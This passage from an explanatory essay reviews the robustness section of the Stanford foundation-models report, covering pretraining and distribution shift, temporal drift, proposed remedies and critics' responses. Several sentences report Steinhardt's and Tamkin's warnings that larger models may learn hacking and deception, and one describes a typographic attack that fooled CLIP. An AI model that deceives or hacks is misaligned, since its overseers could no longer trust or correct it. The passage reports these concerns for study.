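They began by comparing 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on drawings. On ImageNetV2, the best of them gained only 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

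Their theory uses logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features. Let $W_{\text{ref}}$ be the space of directions in which the task data vary, and $w_{\text{init}}$ the weights from pretraining. If the training loss has a minimum, gradient descent converges to

$$\hat{w} = w^{*}_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the task data. The second is the part of the pretrained weights that concerns directions absent from those data. Suppose the features are shape, grass and darkness, and every labelled photograph was taken in daylight, so darkness is always zero. The labelled photographs then determine the weights on shape and grass, whatever the model learned before, and only the weight on darkness is kept from pretraining. Pretraining can therefore help the classifier recognize cows at night, but it can't stop the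 classifier from using grass.

Neural networks are more complicated, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. Two of the changes were "in-support", meaning that any test image could plausibly have appeared in training. In one, half the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the rest had a random tint, while all the test images had random tints. In the other, classes that were common in training were rare at test time, and vice versa. The other two changes were "out-of-support" because they introduced something new at test time, either tints absent from training or upside-down images.

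The pretrained models had almost no effective robustness on the in-support changes and a substantial amount on the out-of-support ones. The pattern was the same for two pretrained models and three ways of fine-tuning. Very gentle fine-tuning preserved some robustness to the misleading tint but reduced overall accuracy.

For natural shifts, the researchers trained a classifier to estimate how likely each test image was to have come from ImageNet. Pretraining helped much more on the drawings and renditions that looked unlike ImageNet, even after the researchers adjusted for image difficulty. However, only 162 of about 51,000 drawings looked enough like ImageNet to count as in-support, so there is little evidence about that group. ImageNetV2 fits this pattern less well, because pretraining barely helped even on its 8,080 out-of-support photographs. The researchers suggest these photographs may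 be harder but not truly new.

If pretraining and bias correction solve different problems, they should work best together. The team tried this on WILDS satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2012 and test images from 2016 and 2017, and measured accuracy on the region where the model did worst. They combined a pretrained CLIP model with a method that retrains the last layer so that every region counts equally. Each technique helped alone, the two together helped more, and they mostly corrected errors on different images.

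Their other remedy was to replace the task data. In CelebA, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. The researchers took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to show the opposite hair colour. In these 64 pictures, age, face and clothing do not predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on them gave much better worst-group results than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, and overall accuracy stayed high. The model even worked well on men, who were absent from the 64 pictures. A model without pretraining needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy.

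This division is sharper than Section 4.8's for a fine-tuned model, because a developer can apply it before choosing a remedy. It also shows that extrapolation is the one place where pretraining can help, not simply a weakness of pretraining. But the division is a matter of degree. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 90% of training images the misleading tint, pretraining helped somewhat, probably because the exceptions had become rare enough to resemble new data. They explain the language results of Tu and colleagues in the same way.

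Their rule also largely leaves out bias from pretraining itself, which Section 4.8 does discuss. The zero-shot gap on Waterbirds, for example, arose without any task data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a related case, in which tennis balls misled a model pretrained on ImageNet in an unrelated task. The rule can identify where pretraining could help, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model has learned anything useful there.

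### Extrapolation and temporal drift

Section 4.8 gives three examples of failed extrapolation. Language models couldn't handle changes in facts or language without retraining. CLIP did badly on satellite images when used zero-shot. Pretraining on ImageNet did little to improve large models' performance on medical images.

Only the example about changed facts involves time. The satellite and medical examples are mainly about what the pretraining data contained, so they are weak evidence about the limits of pretraining in general. The same section reports that pretraining on satellite images improves accuracy in new places. ImageNet's everyday photographs are a narrow basis for learning to read X-rays.

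*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* uses the term "concept shift" for cases where the relationship between input and label changes. If a country elects a new president, for example, the right answer to "Who is the president?" changes, and a model can't learn the new answer from older data, however much it has.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which Koh co-authored, tested how well models trained on data from earlier years predict later ones. Its five datasets cover American school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. Performance fell by 20% on average between the training period and the later one. The paper compared 13 training methods, and those designed for robustness or continual learning did not substantially beat standard training.

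As with WILDS, the team chose datasets with large drops, so 20% isn't an estimate of how much a typical model degrades over time. The comparison also focuses on training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of broad pretraining. It is more useful for showing that temporal drift takes different forms. Titles about attacks on neural networks once belonged mostly to computer security and later appeared more often in machine learning, which is concept shift. The yearbook task is to identify a student's gender from portraits taken before 1970 and then from later ones. A hairstyle that was a good clue in 1950 might mislead in 1975, so this case also involves a spurious correlation.

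The 2021 claim about facts still holds in 2026 for a model with fixed parameters, because nothing that happens after training can change what the parameters contain. But the claim is too strong for a deployed system that can search the web or a database and add the results to the model's input. If a law changed last week, such a system can find the new text and answer from it without retraining.

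Search helps only if the system looks up the fact even when the model already has a confident, outdated answer, and if someone has published the new fact where the system can find it. It would help with a headline about a recent event, but probably not with predicting which patients will return to hospital after treatments have changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts new laws, tools and programming interfaces among the shifts that language models face. It argues that robustness now requires continuing monitoring, because the conditions of use keep changing and one benchmark score can't show that a model will stay robust.

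### The proposed remedies

Section 4.8 proposes several ways to make foundation models more robust. One is to choose data augmentation carefully, which means training on altered copies of the data, such as rotated or recoloured images, so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. The co-authors cite a study in which training with rotated images could help on tasks where orientation doesn't matter, but not necessarily on tasks where the model must ignore something else.

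Koh returned to this problem with Irena Gao and others in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023). They randomise the features that differ between domains without helping the task, and keep those that differ but do help. In wildlife photographs, for example, the background changes from camera to camera, but it also shows the habitat, which is a clue to the species. Putting each animal on a random background would destroy that clue, but using a background from a similar habitat would preserve it. For tissue slides, the obvious feature to vary is the colour of the stain.

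The 64 edited portraits used by Cohen-Wang and colleagues follow a similar principle, since the editing changed only hair colour. But somebody has to know which features to vary, so targeted augmentation is somewhat less general than pretraining, though it is a more reliable fix.

Metadata could supply some of the missing knowledge automatically. In the poverty example, each satellite image comes with coordinates and climate readings. A model given these as extra inputs may learn rules that hold only in Nigeria. The co-authors instead suggest making the model predict them during pretraining, which encourages it to learn visual features related to climate and location. They cite a study led by Xie in which this improved OOD accuracy.

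They were less sure how varied the pretraining data should be. Broad data cover more shifts, but further pretraining on satellite images or specialised text had clearly improved results in those fields. They left the question open, and later evidence suggests that variety and quantity are not all that matters. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a carefully filtered set of about a billion images, lost 9.4 points on the hard backgrounds, while a model of the same design trained on two billion less carefully filtered images lost 16.0.

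## How the report was received

Most of the public argument about the report concerned its name and ambitions, and very little concerned robustness. Seven researchers wrote five extended commentaries. In one, Girish Sastry argued that developers have many options between publishing a model and withholding it, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022). The other four deal with grounding, reliability, emergent behaviour and education. None of the four discusses Section 4.8 by name or mentions Koh, and only one has a sentence about robustness. They are criticisms of a report by more than 100 people, not of Koh himself.

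In October 2021, Bommasani and Liang published *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a post answering some of the objections. They thank Koh and 15 others for comments on it, but this doesn't show that he agreed with all of it.

### The name

The dispute began at Stanford's launch workshop in August 2021. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, the previous December after a conflict over a paper on large language models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Tech Brew that the new term would separate the models from this history, because anyone who searched for "foundation model" wouldn't find it (*At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, 2021). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether "don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions about how to use the models.

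Bommasani and Liang admitted that a new name could obscure earlier criticism. They kept "foundation model" because "large language model" leaves out models of images, proteins and much else. They had also considered "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model", and made the choice through a tournament at the Stanford center. They pointed out that a foundation can be shaky, and said they did not believe that these models alone were the foundation of AI. The broader term suits Section 4.8, where the leading example, CLIP, is not a language model.

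### Grounding and reliability

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air" at the workshop. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, he explains that language models learn from text alone, whereas he thinks intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, as it does in babies. But he liked the idea of training big general models and adapting them, and in 2014 his own group had pretrained a model on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to detect objects. His commentary therefore gives no reason to doubt Section 4.8's first claim.

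Bommasani and Liang agreed that grounding matters but replied that some foundation models already had it, such as CLIP and MERLOT, a model that learns from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. These examples answer the complaint about text, but Malik also wanted models to act. CLIP is limited to photographs that people chose to take and can't pick up a toy cow and turn it around, as a child can. Their third example, PIGLeT, comes closer because it connects a language model to a neural model of how objects behave.

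In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis attacked the report more broadly. They argued that programmers can build a word processor because the operating system underneath it is almost perfectly reliable, and that foundation models had no comparable reliability. They gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis also accused the report of ignoring older methods and of magical thinking, because its authors kept assuming that somebody would solve such problems.

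In their one sentence on robustness, they complain that the discussion contains no ideas from software engineering. This is true of Section 4.8, where the co-authors propose nothing like a routine for testing each new version of a model or monitoring it in use. The report's data section has some such ideas, including keeping old versions of datasets, checking models on important subgroups, and detecting when changes in the data mean that a model needs an update. These would help with temporal drift, but Section 4.8 refers to the data section only for harmful associations.

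Marcus and Davis also write that the report never mentions overfitting, which they describe as memorising superficial patterns instead of learning what lies beneath them. Section 4.8 doesn't use the word, but its pages on spurious correlations cover something very close to this. Overfitting in the usual sense is a different problem. An ID test exposes a model that has memorised its training photographs, because the model does worse on new photographs from the same farm, whereas a model that relies on grass passes that test and fails on the beach. Xie, Koh and their co-authors do touch on overfitting in the usual sense when they cite a special case in which building on a frozen pretrained model lets the newly trained part be simpler, which improves both ID and OOD accuracy.

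Two of the other complaints don't fit Section 4.8 well. Marcus and Davis say the report doesn't discuss how existing knowledge of a field could help, but the section's co-authors recommend building known structure into pretraining, such as the location and climate of each satellite image. The complaint about magical thinking doesn't fit well either, because the section says foundation models "cannot be assumed to automatically extrapolate". *Accuracy on the Line* had found that nearest neighbours and random forests, two of the supposedly neglected methods, fell on the same line as neural networks for many shifts, so going back to them would not have made models more robust.

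Some of the commentary is now out of date. In 2021, Marcus and Davis thought it wasn't obvious how a foundation model could convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, because such models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database. They also called the models' practical impact modest outside a few language applications. Coding agents, which let a model write and run programs, can now look up the exchange rate and do the multiplication. According to Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), these agents became reliable enough for everyday use in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

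A sceptic could credit the surrounding software. One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that these tools, with their loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, are really symbolic AI, meaning AI built from explicit rules. That may be a fair point against the idea that making models bigger is enough, but it doesn't support the claim that such tasks are out of reach for systems built on foundation models. Reliability in everyday coding also doesn't show how well a model handles unfamiliar hospitals or countries.

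### Pearl and the limits of data

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causal reasoning, asked on Twitter by what scientific principle foundation models could get around "the theoretical limitations of data-centric methods". He had long argued that questions about causes form a ladder with three rungs: what goes with what, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Data from the first rung alone are not enough to answer questions from the other two.

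Suppose half of a hospital's patients receive a drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 40% of the rest. Perhaps doctors chose the patients at random and the drug doubles the recovery rate. Or perhaps the drug does nothing, and doctors gave it to exactly the half with mild cases, who recover 80% of the time anyway. The records of treatment and recovery look the same either way:

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{drug}) = 0.8$$

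But if the hospital gave everyone the drug, the results would differ:

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{drug})) = 0.8 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.5\times0.8 + 0.5\times0.4 = 0.6$$

A million more records of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. Somebody has to know how the doctors chose, record how ill each patient was, or run an experiment.

Koh and his co-authors concede something similar in Section 4.8, writing that training at scale "need not fully address the root issue" of finding features that predict well in training but not in testing. Their problem is sometimes easier than Pearl's, though. Tin roofs can indicate poverty in both Nigeria and Malawi without causing it, and a model that estimates poverty only needs that link to hold in both countries.

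Bommasani and Liang don't mention Pearl's question. They come closest to answering it when they suggest that foundation models could speed up the slower calculations in causal networks by quickly proposing answers. Somebody would still have to supply the causal network.

Pearl later gave up part of the objection. In an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, published as *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he said he had overlooked the causal information in text. A model can learn from books what happens when people intervene, just as students do. After some prompting, ChatGPT had worked out that a prisoner facing two riflemen would have died even if one had held his fire. Pearl still thought it had no causal model of its own and would need the same prompting again to solve an inoculation problem with the same structure. Zečević and colleagues likewise argue in *Causal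 Parrots* that language models recite causal facts from their training text. According to a February 2026 post quoted by New Savanna (2026), Pearl still holds that larger models can't overcome certain mathematical limits.

His concession helps language models more than the image models in Section 4.8, because a medical textbook describes what a drug does, while an unlabelled satellite photograph doesn't show why a village is poor.

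Models can also run experiments, which gives them evidence from the second rung. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), people and language models chose their own tests to find out which objects set off a detector. Some of the best models came close to human accuracy, but they often explored less efficiently. Pearl had told Mackenzie that learning from interventions puts a machine at "level one and three-fourths", because it can't work out the effect of a move it hasn't tried.

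### Shared models, shared failures

Jacob Steinhardt was friendlier to the report in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He agreed with its two main themes: emergence, by which he means new behaviour that appears as models grow, and homogenization, the reliance of many systems on the same few models. But he complained that the report stopped short of the conclusions. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic had appeared with only a 30-fold increase in size, so he expected hacking and deception to emerge too, perhaps suddenly. He thought homogenization would then slow the response, because a model or dataset is hard to replace when so much else depends on it.

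For robustness, this means that testing one model may reveal little about a larger successor, and that developers may be slow to remove a spurious correlation they already know about. Bommasani and Liang warn that harm can spread from a single model to countless applications, but they don't discuss deception or slow institutions. The criticism is a little unfair to the report's AI safety section, where Alex Tamkin and three others wrote that models might learn deception from human data or from training in simulated worlds.

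Tamkin and his co-authors also extended Section 4.8's argument. They warned that if one foundation model runs several critical systems, a single weakness could make them all fail together, including the safeguards. Suppose a power plant's control system and its backup each fail on 1% of unusual inputs. Both would fail on one such input in 10,000 if the failures were independent, but the figure could be close to one in 100 if both were built on the same model and had the same weaknesses. A backup pretrained on different data might reduce this risk, since CLIP and its copy trained on LAION-400M did well on different test sets.

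In the security section, Florian Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li take a more hopeful view of the same robustness evidence. They note that CLIP handles natural shifts surprisingly well, but that foundation models had gained little resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. They ask whether robustness to natural shifts could help with adversarial examples, and see some reason for optimism where attackers have little computing power or can send the model only a few queries.

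However, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet Sketch is very different from resistance to attack, because it is an average over drawings that nobody made to fool it, while an attacker needs only one input that fails. The security section itself describes how CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because somebody had stuck a label reading "iPod" on it, an example Marcus and Davis also use. That attack takes a pen and paper, so limits on computing power wouldn't prevent it.

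### The education section

*Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (Blodgett and Madaio, 2021) is the only one of these commentaries aimed at a section Koh co-wrote. Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio, both at Microsoft Research, doubted that large models would bring good teaching to everyone. They pointed out that supporters of free online university courses had promised much the same, but most people who completed them were already well educated and lived in richer countries.

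Blodgett and Madaio also objected to the proposed training data. The education section suggests that models learn to give feedback from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Blodgett and Madaio say that answers there are often poor teaching and that the culture drives away women and beginners. The section also suggests Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly English books. A model trained on such text may treat the dominant form of English as the norm, and pupils who write in another dialect may have to change how they write. This is partly a distribution shift, so the broader data that Section 4.8 recommends could help. It wouldn't address their other main objection, that teachers and students have little say when a few organisations choose the data and the tasks. Bommasani and Liang agreed that a few well-funded groups controlled development, and said this should change.

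### Later influence

The influence of Section 4.8 is hard to measure from citations, because a citation of the whole report doesn't show which section a researcher used. Researchers did keep working on its questions. In December 2023, Roelofs, Yang and colleagues organised a workshop on distribution shifts and foundation models at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The nine organisers included Koh, Sagawa and Hashimoto, who had co-written Section 4.8.

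According to the NeurIPS (2023) workshop page, fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several WILDS datasets, but large gaps between ID and OOD performance remained and fine-tuning could reduce robustness. Section 4.8 had argued much the same. However, the page doesn't cite the report, and three people were involved in both, so the similarity is poor evidence that the section had persuaded anyone else. At the workshop, Mayilvahanan and colleagues spoke about their study of how far CLIP's training data overlap with its tests. The organisers also asked how distribution shifts affect models that generate text or images, for example when given a kind of prompt that was rare in training. Section 4.8 had dealt mostly with classification and prediction.

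The term "foundation model" spread much further than the section did. According to a Stanford HAI issue brief, a 2023 US executive order called for a government report on open foundation models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" rather than "foundation model".
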